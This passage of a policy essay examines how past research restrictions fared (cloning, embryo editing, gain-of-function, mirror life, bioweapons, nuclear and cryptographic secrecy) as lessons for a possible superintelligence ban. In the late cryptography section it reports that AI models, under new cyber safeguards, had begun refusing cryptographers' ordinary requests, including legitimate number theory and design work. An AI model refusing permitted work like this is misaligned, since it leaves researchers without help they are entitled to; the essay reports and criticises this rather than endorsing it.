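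The guidelines are still in force. In August 2026, NIH published a draft replacement policy (NIH 2026) and took comments until October. The draft would extend oversight to all biohazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research.

### Human cloning

Dolly the sheep was born in July 1996. Scientists had put the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an egg emptied of its own nucleus, then prompted the egg to develop. Reproductive cloning uses this technique to produce a child, while therapeutic cloning stops at an early embryo, which is used as a source of stem cells.

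Many countries made reproductive cloning a crime. In 2001, Britain set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for placing in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation, and in 2004, France set a penalty of thirty years. The United States has no federal ban. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2001 and 2003 that would have banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning, but neither passed the Senate. According to Marchant and Pope, many members of Congress refused to ban reproductive cloning, which almost everyone opposed, unless the same law also banned therapeutic cloning.

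Disagreement about therapeutic cloning also prevented a United Nations treaty banning reproductive cloning, although every country that took a position favoured such a ban. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning, with 84 countries in favour, 34 against and 37 abstaining.

American state legislators had trouble wording bans on cloning. Marchant and Pope count bills in at least 26 states, with at least 14 different definitions of cloning. Some bills forbade cloning any cell or molecule, which would have criminalised almost all of genetics. Others would apparently have outlawed identical twins. Britain avoided these problems by forbidding only a single act at the end of the cloning process.

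Nobody has shown that a cloned child has been born. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group that believes in extraterrestrial creators, announced one in December 2002 but never produced evidence. Cloning techniques improved, however. In 2013 researchers in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, and in 2018 a laboratory in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys, after transferring 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers.

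It is hard to say how much of this restraint the laws produced, since they may mostly have confirmed what scientists and parents had already decided. The United States has had no cloned births either, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims the power to stop an attempt. Few people want a clone, because infertile couples have other options, and a failure rate like that of the monkeys would make any attempt appalling.

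### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting person can pass the change on. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third edited child was born later.

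Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting such embryos but carried no criminal penalty. Prosecutors therefore charged He Jiankui with "illegal medical practices", and he served a three-year sentence, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* recounts. China has since made implanting an edited or cloned embryo a specific crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

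He Jiankui had broken a well-known norm. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had called it irresponsible to use heritable gene editing in patients before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Several American scientists learned of He's plans or of the pregnancy, but none raised a public alarm. The work became public because a journalist found the trial's registration and because He wanted credit for the result.

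No one is known to have repeated the experiment, but people are preparing to, and three American startups interested in it drew attention in 2025. That May, three organisations representing makers of gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call in November, citing commercial efforts to make the practice seem normal (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Their members treat patients who have already been born, so they also have a business reason to fear a scandal over edited babies.

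Some of the startups looked abroad. The Genetic Literacy Project carried a report that Bootstrap Bio planned human trials in 2026 or 2027 in Honduras, where it might avoid American rules. Business Standard reported that Preventive, which had raised about $30 million, was considering places such as the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap Bio closed in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026. The Center for Genetics and Society attributes both closures to money trouble and internal conflict, so they are weak evidence about the strength of the law. Manhattan's co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which was testing its editing technology on cells by September, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026). *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) reported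 that Preventive was still active in May.

Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban is a clause in the budget that Congress has to renew each year. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that the Broad Institute, which licenses two of the more precise editing methods, also forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes. But nonprofit institutions and government agencies can use the methods in internal research without a written licence.

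Technical problems have probably done as much as any rule to limit the editing of human embryos. CRISPR may edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it cannot know whether the rest are sound. But methods are improving. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) covered experiments that used base editing on embryos, a method that rewrites DNA without cutting through both strands.

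Medical demand for heritable editing is tiny, because couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually screen their embryos and implant a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve parents who would pass one of 19 single-gene disorders to every embryo. In India, perhaps 200 couples are certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia. Max Berry, a biologist and company founder, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that heritable editing was therefore only for enhancement, and that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. Many experts doubt that editing could produce smarter babies, but if it could, demand could become very large.

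Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the critic of brain emulation research who writes as TsviBT, co-founded the group that organized that meeting. He wants to speed up a technology that many countries forbid, which shows that people who agree some research is too dangerous to allow can still disagree about what to prohibit.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could cause a human pandemic, and critics feared that the altered version could. Such experiments are called gain-of-function research because they give an organism new abilities. They are a standard example of dual-use research, whose results can be used for both harmless and dangerous purposes.

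Flu researchers paused this work voluntarily for about a year. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected about twenty projects. NIH soon exempted several, including work to produce mice that can catch MERS, which researchers needed to test treatments. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing risky proposals one at a time, but very few reached the reviewers.

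The COVID-19 pandemic revived the dispute because some people suspect the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and to write stricter rules. The U.S. Government issued the resulting policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), in July. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director described the policy as the first explicit prohibition of such work.

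The policy lists seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

An experiment loses federal funding if it could cause serious harm to society and is meant to produce one of these outcomes, produces one, or carries a substantial risk of producing one.

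Before applying for a grant, a researcher must declare in writing whether the work might fall under these definitions. If it might, the researcher and a university committee of at least five experts weigh the risks and benefits. A single government-wide body then reviews the proposals that agencies are considering, normally within 90 days, and recommends whether to fund them. It may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that no such risk exists. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years.

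The policy is a condition of American federal funding, so a company with no federal money can still do the experiments, although officials are considering new laws to cover private work. Universities that receive federal money must report risky work that others pay for. Purely computational research remains allowed unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. The policy cannot bind other countries' weapons programmes.

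Scientists disagree sharply about the policy. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that broad categories will hamper the response to outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some people who want tighter rules fear the wording will confuse researchers. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told 许 that the policy could be either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to frighten people away from all research on infectious disease.

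Their worry has some support. About half of the 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which is unlikely to cause the next pandemic because it spreads slowly and responds to treatment. But if officials wait until they are certain which experiments are dangerous, an accident may happen first.

The new system is only partly in place. The policy gave agencies until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The suspensions continue until both the guidance and the review process exist.

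### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

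In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise and destroy microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without much resistance. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might find enough to eat, since some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and nobody could remove it once it had spread. Some of the signatories had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up her project.

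The warning spread quickly, and the international scientific community took up the subject, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. UNESCO's bioethics advisers recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025. The new American policy denies federal money for creating mirror organisms, which it classifies as making an agent more harmful. No government had banned the research by law when 许 reported on that policy.

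John Glass, a synthetic biologist, told *Nature* that almost everyone considers creating mirror life "a very, very bad idea". *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) finds that preventing it is harder than this suggests, and *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes some scientists pressing for a ban and others for heavy restrictions. Prevention is difficult because some of the steps toward a living mirror cell are useful in themselves. Mirror-image proteins could make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would make them much easier to produce, but it would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Researchers who agree that the bacterium shouldn't be created therefore disagree about whether to build the ribosome.

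Of these cases, mirror life most resembles superintelligence. Its critics fear an irreversible catastrophe from something that does not yet exist, and useful research leads toward it. But the restraint has hardly been tested so far. The fact that nobody built a mirror bacterium in two years is weak evidence that restraint works if nobody could have built one anyway.

### How Marchant and Pope's objections hold up

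Scientists and companies do look for permissive countries, as Marchant and Pope expected. Cline went to Israel and Italy, and the embryo-editing companies considered Honduras and the United Arab Emirates. But no one in these five cases has verifiably achieved the forbidden result by moving. Cline's patients did not benefit, and his funder at home punished him for his work abroad. He Jiankui did not move. Relocation looks like a serious weakness in the restrictions, but it has not been decisive so far, perhaps because few people have wanted the forbidden results badly enough.

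Experience has supported the complaint that restrictions are imprecise. The cloning bills were worded so broadly that they covered twins, and the 2025 suspensions included tuberculosis research. The British cloning law shows that legislators can be precise, but it did this by leaving the research alone and banning only the final step, placing the embryo in a woman. That was enough for cloning, but a ban on superintelligence or mirror life would have to cover earlier steps, where imprecise rules and the difficulty of predicting benefits cause the most harm.

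Insulin is the best evidence that bans can block unforeseen benefits, and the MERS mice are a smaller example. Both cases also show that making restrictions temporary or allowing exemptions can remedy this. The scientists at Asilomar and the officials at NIH revised their restrictions within months or a few years.

Marchant and Pope's worry about inertia applies more to statutes than to rules made by officials. The 2026 pathogen policy replaced four earlier ones, from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Researchers in that field have suffered more from changing rules than from outdated ones. A rule that each administration can rewrite is also a poor basis for a lasting prohibition. Politics distorted the cloning debate much as Marchant and Pope describe, and arguments about the origin of COVID-19 have plainly influenced the pathogen rules.

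Professional norms, the alternative Marchant and Pope prefer, have a mixed record. They worked for recombinant DNA and have probably helped to prevent human cloning, but they failed badly with embryo editing. Marchant and Pope had urged scientists to "make a fuss" when colleagues cross ethical lines, yet the people who knew about He Jiankui's work mostly kept quiet, and China then found it needed a criminal law. Marchant and Pope also make an exception for extreme risks, and advocates of a ban on AGI believe AGI is such a risk. The two sides could therefore agree on the principle and still disagree about how dangerous AGI is.

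### Limits that nobody wrote down

Norms can also stop work that nobody meant to forbid. For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Kempner, Perlis and Merz interviewed 41 researchers at leading American departments about whether they or their colleagues had ever refrained from doing or publishing research. According to Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?*, the researchers came from seven fields, including neuroscience, genetics, sociology and computer science.

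About half of the researchers felt constrained by formal limits, such as the restrictions on federal money for embryonic stem cell research. CBS News reported at the time that more felt the effect of unspoken rules about what they could study and how. About 42% said their work had been publicly censured. Many discovered that a subject was off limits only after they had published on it. In *Forbidden Knowledge*, a later article based on 41 interviews, Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) defined the term as knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce.

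These findings partly support Marchant and Pope, because they suggest that colleagues and critics influence research more than regulators do, and without inspectors. But informal limits cannot stop scientists who learn of them only by breaking them. These limits also respond to controversy, which is a poor guide to danger. A study of drug use may provoke far more anger than a more dangerous study of how to alter a virus.

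The interviews cannot show how much research these limits prevented, or whether any of it was dangerous. The 41 interviewees were at prestigious universities and had the most reputation to lose. An entrepreneur with private money, or a scientist who hopes to become famous by breaking a taboo, may react differently. If anything, the study suggests that a vague legal ban would stop more work by cautious academics than lawmakers intended, and less work by everyone else.

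### What seems to explain compliance

The table gives rough judgements on four conditions that might explain why people obeyed.

| Case | Demand for the result | Cost of entry | Visibility | Agreement among scientists | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | High, but researchers could wait | Low for a trained laboratory | Low until publication | Broad support for a short pause | Pause ended in 1975; guidelines under revision |
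| Reproductive cloning | Low | Moderate | High once a birth is announced | Almost complete | No verified birth |
| Heritable editing | Low for disease, perhaps high for enhancement | Low and falling | High once a birth is announced | Broad opposition to use now | Three known children; companies preparing |
| More dangerous pathogens | Moderate, mainly from researchers | Moderate | High for federal grants, low for private work | Deep division | Federal funding stopped, private work legal |
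| Mirror life | Low for organisms, higher for mirror molecules | Very high | Uncertain | Broad on organisms, weak on earlier steps | Nobody can yet build it |

Low demand seems to be the most important reason these restrictions have held. Cloning has stayed rare in both law-abiding and lax countries, as one would expect if hardly anyone wants it. The recombinant DNA pause looks like an exception, since biologists wanted the results very much, but they only had to wait. None of the cases here involved a long prohibition that held despite high demand.

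Agreement among scientists helps restrictions work. It made the 1974 pause possible without any law, and the lack of it has kept the pathogen rules in dispute. Agreement does not stop a determined individual when the work is cheap, as He Jiankui showed with a small team and equipment that many fertility clinics could assemble. High costs can make such defiance harder, because a project that needs many specialists also needs many people to keep quiet. Visibility has mattered less than one might expect. He's experiment became known mainly because he publicised it, after the children had been born.

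AGI would be harder to restrict, because low demand seems to be the condition that matters most. Demand for AGI from companies, governments and researchers is enormous, and AI scientists are far from agreed that it should be forbidden. The high cost of developing it would make a ban easier to enforce, at least while training needs large data centres. Mirror life is also expensive to develop, but there is much less demand for it.

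Five cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. Even if each condition were only high or low, there would be sixteen combinations, and five cases cover at most five. The conditions also tend to occur together. Scientists find it easier to agree to give up something that few people want, so low demand may explain outcomes that seem to result from agreement. The penalties differed too, from a disapproving letter to thirty years in prison, and technical difficulty protected several of the bans throughout. Secret violations would not appear in the table.

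Twenty-five years without a cloned child is just about compatible with a ban that fails once every eight years on average. If violations happened at random at that rate, or about 0.12 a year, the chance of seeing none in 25 years would be e<sup>−0.12 × 25</sup>, or about 5%. That failure rate might be acceptable for cloning, but not for a technology that could kill everyone the first time a ban failed.

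## How have restrictions on weapons research and secret knowledge fared?

He Jiankui and the other scientists who broke rules on biological research acted without their governments' help. A government that decides to break a prohibition can pay thousands of people, keep them behind fences and punish anyone who talks. The Soviet Union did this with biological weapons for almost twenty years. Governments have also tried to restrict knowledge, especially in nuclear physics and cryptography, where a few pages can do harm.

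### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promised never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of kinds or in amounts that they could not justify for medicine, defence or another peaceful use. This central promise does not mention research. Members also had to destroy any such stocks they already held. The rule depends on purpose, so a state may grow anthrax to test a vaccine.

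The Biological Weapons Convention created no body to carry out inspections. A member that suspected another of a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it expanded its weapons programme at about the time it joined. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which made civilian drugs and vaccines but also worked secretly on weapons. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme. By his account it employed about 60,000 people at its peak, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan,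 could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in 220 days.

The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials accused them of hiding a weapons accident but could not prove it, and some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then visited the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound during the day.

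By then, Western governments had learned much more about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leadership in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited several of the sites. Their Soviet hosts wasted time, kept them out of some rooms and offered innocent explanations for suspicious equipment. Yeltsin ordered the offensive work to stop in 1992, but Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

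Inspections might not have exposed the programme quickly, since the visitors of 1991 knew what to look for and still got no confession. But without any inspections, the Soviet government hardly had to lie, and it could not check its own suspicions about the Americans. Alibek said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought the weapons had little military value.

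The Soviet case weakens the hope, drawn from the record of civilian biology, that large projects are hard to hide because so many people must keep quiet. If the programme employed 30,000 people on average between 1975 and 1989, 420,000 person-years of work produced one defector who could describe it convincingly. At that rate, a secret project of 500 people would run for more than 800 years on average before producing such a defector. The rate would be much higher in a country where scientists can travel and talk to journalists, and most Soviet workers knew only fragments of the programme. Still, a treaty that relies on insiders to expose violations will work worst in the kind of state most likely to violate it.

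### Secrets from birth

Government information usually becomes secret when an official classifies it. In the United States, however, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone conceives it, unless the government has released it. Congress created this rule, often known as "born secret", in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which calls such information Restricted Data. On its face, the rule covers a private citizen who works out a bomb design without seeing a government document. The government can ask a court to stop publication and prosecute people who pass the information on.

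*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, tested the rule in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, factory tours and interviews. He wanted to show that secrecy kept voters ignorant without keeping anyone safe. The government learned of his article before it appeared and went to court.

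In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the article. He accepted that it would not let a reader build a bomb, but thought it might help a country that was trying to. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, which would be worse than the damage to free speech from wrongly blocking it. People who want to ban AGI research weigh errors in the same way, but the argument is strong only if the information significantly affects the danger.

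The case soon collapsed. A researcher had found a report with sensitive weapon details on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, because officials had declassified it by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. One of them printed it on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. The magazine published Morland's article that November. No appeal court ruled, so it remains unclear whether the government can constitutionally apply the rule to ideas that private citizens work out for themselves.

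The injunction delayed one article by about six months and encouraged other people to work out the secret. Yet no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of what Morland or Hansen wrote. A builder would first need a working fission bomb, and therefore plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. That difficulty did more than secrecy to keep hydrogen bombs from spreading. A born-secret rule for AI algorithms would have similar support only as long as dangerous systems needed rare hardware that governments could control.

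### Secrecy orders on patents

American law also restricts inventions outside nuclear physics. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can forbid an inventor to publish or discuss an invention if a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. This applies even to inventors who paid for the work themselves. An order lasts a year, but the agencies can have it renewed repeatedly. Anyone who breaks one can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation, but they have to show what the secrecy cost them.

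The number of secrecy orders in force passed 6,000 in 2022, according to Patent Office figures obtained by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long campaigned against excessive secrecy. The office has lately issued roughly a hundred new orders a year, while receiving about 600,000 applications. At that pace, 6,000 orders would take sixty years to accumulate, so many of them must be decades old.

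The system costs the government little to run because patent applicants describe their own inventions. It does nothing about people who never apply, such as a company that can keep a valuable AI algorithm as a trade secret. It also works badly on ideas that have already spread. In 1987, at the Army's request, the government placed a secrecy order on a method three Israeli scientists had invented for proving one's identity without revealing a password. The scientists had already presented it at conferences abroad, and the government soon withdrew the order.

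### The National Security Agency and the professors

The National Security Agency (NSA) makes and breaks codes for the American government. Until the 1970s it had little competition from universities. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. The following year three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a related, practical system that still protects much of the internet.

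In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private member of the main society of electrical engineers, warned the society that publishing cryptography research might break the law on exporting weapons. That October, Hellman presented two papers at a conference in place of his student coauthors because Stanford's lawyer worried about the students' legal position. In 1978 the government placed a secrecy order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, but withdrew the order within weeks, after he and his university protested.

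The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981, a panel convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended a voluntary scheme. Researchers would send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask them to change or withhold parts, though they could refuse. Davida, a panel member, dissented, arguing that restraints on this research were unnecessary and would damage it. Some researchers sent in their papers and the agency seldom objected, but the practice faded as the field grew and became more international.

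Later disclosures show how long secrecy about mathematics can last. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the NSA's British counterpart, found the essence of RSA in 1973, four years before the MIT team did. By 1974, IBM's cryptographers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Academics published it around 1990, about sixteen years later. Delays like these are useful if a government needs time to prepare, but they could not support a permanent prohibition.

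### Cryptography and AI in December 2026

AI has reopened the dispute. At first, AI companies published what their models found. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

Other discoveries that year were more worrying. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were advancing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography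 Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any remaining work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. In mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer had reportedly told staff to stop using its AI on such problems because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

It is unclear how fully the companies complied. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had paused. Two unnamed sources in a Reuters report, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that all three had, with Anthropic on hold since October and Google nearly stopped since November.

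On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses that their researchers had separately found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had reported the weaknesses to the government. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and said they were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks. The statement did not mention a pause, and the companies defended testing models for these abilities because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

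For support they cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that people who find a dangerous weakness should be careful about when and how they disclose it, but objects to slowing the discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many capable people have tried and failed to break it, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. Goldwasser also doubts that mathematical discoveries can be kept inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but the history of RSA and differential cryptanalysis supports her doubts about keeping discoveries contained.

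The NSA may want more than a pause. Geo News reports that its proposals include security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users can do, and a rule or arrangement that lets the agency see any important code-breaking result first. The reporters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told them that foreign companies would do the forbidden research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Castro (2026) adds in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave Americans more exposed to attack. On 8 December the NSA answered that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was helping the companies protect themselves from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US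 NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

That same day Anthropic extended its own restrictions to all customers. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announced measures to stop people using its models to find new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, quotes the company's admission that the safeguards may also block the design of new cryptography and some work in number theory. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on one of its models. That figure is a poor measure of the harm to research, because cryptographers are a tiny share of the customers.

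Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, believes that the NSA could now get the control over academic research it has sought for half a century. He was already hearing from colleagues that AI models had begun to refuse their ordinary requests. He has a point about the means of control, because in 1981 the agency needed the cooperation of researchers at many universities, who could work with pencil and paper. If the best research now depends on models run by three American companies, officials only have to persuade those companies, and the restrictions will affect other researchers without their consent.

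This makes a restriction quick to impose, but only while foreign developers stay behind. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by only 90 days. If the gap is the same in cryptography, Chinese developers could reach Anthropic's stopping point by about mid-January 2027. The American companies would still have some advantage, since their general models would have kept improving and they could resume with better ones.

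The pause has a better rationale than most prohibitions because the time has a known use: engineers need it to install existing standards that the new weaknesses do not affect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to such standards in the first half of 2027. Much of the rest of the world will take longer, and no upgrade can protect messages that spies have already copied, but even a few months of secrecy would help. Advocates of a halt on superintelligence have no finished remedy to install, so they would need secrecy to last much longer.

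### Skills that people lose when they stop practising

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued in a 1995 article on the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons that much dangerous knowledge cannot be written down, although all these efforts at secrecy assume it can. Some knowledge is explicit, such as an equation or a blueprint. The rest is tacit, which means that people acquire it through practice, pass it on by working together and often cannot put it into words. If nobody practises, the tacit knowledge disappears as people retire and die. A later generation would still have the documents but would have to reinvent much of the weapon.

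They based this partly on interviews with American bomb designers, who said that newcomers needed years of work alongside experienced colleagues to develop good judgement. Computer simulations helped, but designers had to know when to distrust them. Historical evidence supported the same conclusion. The founders of Los Alamos had expected a fairly small group to design the bomb once the physics was clear, but the laboratory eventually employed thousands. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but still needed four years to test a copy.

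The Soviet delay is ambiguous evidence, because the country also had to find uranium and build reactors. An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that tacit knowledge matters less for a basic design. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a fission bomb from public information. In under three years they produced a design that experts considered credible. However, they did not have to build the bomb, and tacit knowledge seems to matter most in manufacturing.

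A better example, from after MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, is Fogbank, a secret warhead material that American factories stopped making around 1989. When the government needed more in the 2000s, few records of the process remained and almost everyone who had made it had left. New batches failed until engineers discovered that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, which the earlier makers had not known. Engineers recovered the process after years of work and tens of millions of dollars, so the loss of skill delayed production without preventing it.

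The argument is weaker for software, because a person who copies a trained AI model gets the result of its makers' skill without having to learn it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let people keep using today's AI, so models that can write programs and explain methods would preserve some of the know-how that human experts lost. The student who used GPT-6 to get a virtual fly airborne in two days needed little of the experience that went into the map or the model.

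Training a new frontier system still takes practical skills, such as noticing when a run is going wrong and keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks. A halt on large runs would slowly erode these skills. If a tenth of the experienced people left each year and nobody replaced them, 59% would remain after five years and 12% after twenty. A short moratorium therefore could not rely on the skills being forgotten, though a long one might benefit if AI did not learn them first.

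Brain emulation resembles bomb-making in some ways and software in others. Preparing and slicing a brain takes the kind of laboratory skill MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. If laboratories stopped, a new team might need years to recover the technique. But a finished connectome and a working emulation are both files. A prohibition that began before anyone had mapped a human brain could benefit from lost skill, whereas one that began after the map was public would mostly have to control the computers that could run it.

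Safety researchers would lose their skills too, because people learn how advanced AI systems fail partly by building and testing them. Researchers returning to superintelligence after a twenty-year halt would have no safe example to copy, whereas the Fogbank engineers had old samples to compare with their new batches.

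## How can a law say which research is forbidden?

A scientist who wants to obey a research ban needs to know, before starting an experiment, whether the ban covers it. Britain's cloning law makes this easy because it forbids one physical act, placing a certain kind of embryo in a woman. No single act creates a superintelligence, so people who draft bans on it have to define what is forbidden some other way. They can forbid systems that could cause a particular harm, systems with particular abilities, projects that use more than a set amount of some ingredient, particular techniques, or work done for a particular purpose. Most actual texts combine these approaches, and each approach fails in some cases.

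### Outcomes

Article II of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI with such superhuman abilities that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is based on what people fear and isn't tied to any one technology, so a new kind of AI would not be exempt just because it was built differently.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that a ban defined by the outcome it is meant to prevent is useless as law. If a law forbids whatever leads to human extinction, nobody can prove a violation until extinction has happened, when no court would be left to hear the case. Other laws avoid this problem by targeting a dangerous condition before it causes harm. American export law, for example, punishes people who supply restricted software without a licence,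 whatever they intended.

The criticism is a little unfair to the draft treaty, because "could" refers to an ability and a court need not wait for anyone to use it. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that a system could destroy humanity, and no safe experiment would settle the question. Article II of Scher and colleagues' draft avoids this problem by presuming that any AI development that exceeds the draft's training limits without authorisation is an attempt to create superintelligence. Inspectors therefore never have to prove what the system could do. The treaty exists to prevent the destruction of humanity, but inspectors enforce it through its other definitions.

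The lawyer's post recommends modelling AI rules on the precise numbers used in nuclear control: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The first two are actually the amounts that inspectors treat as enough for one bomb, and the missile figure comes from an informal export arrangement, but officials can still measure against them. An engineer can weigh plutonium, and can calculate a missile's range before anyone builds it. The post's examples for AI, which include an AI's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and deceive people systematically, are much harder to measure.

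### Capabilities

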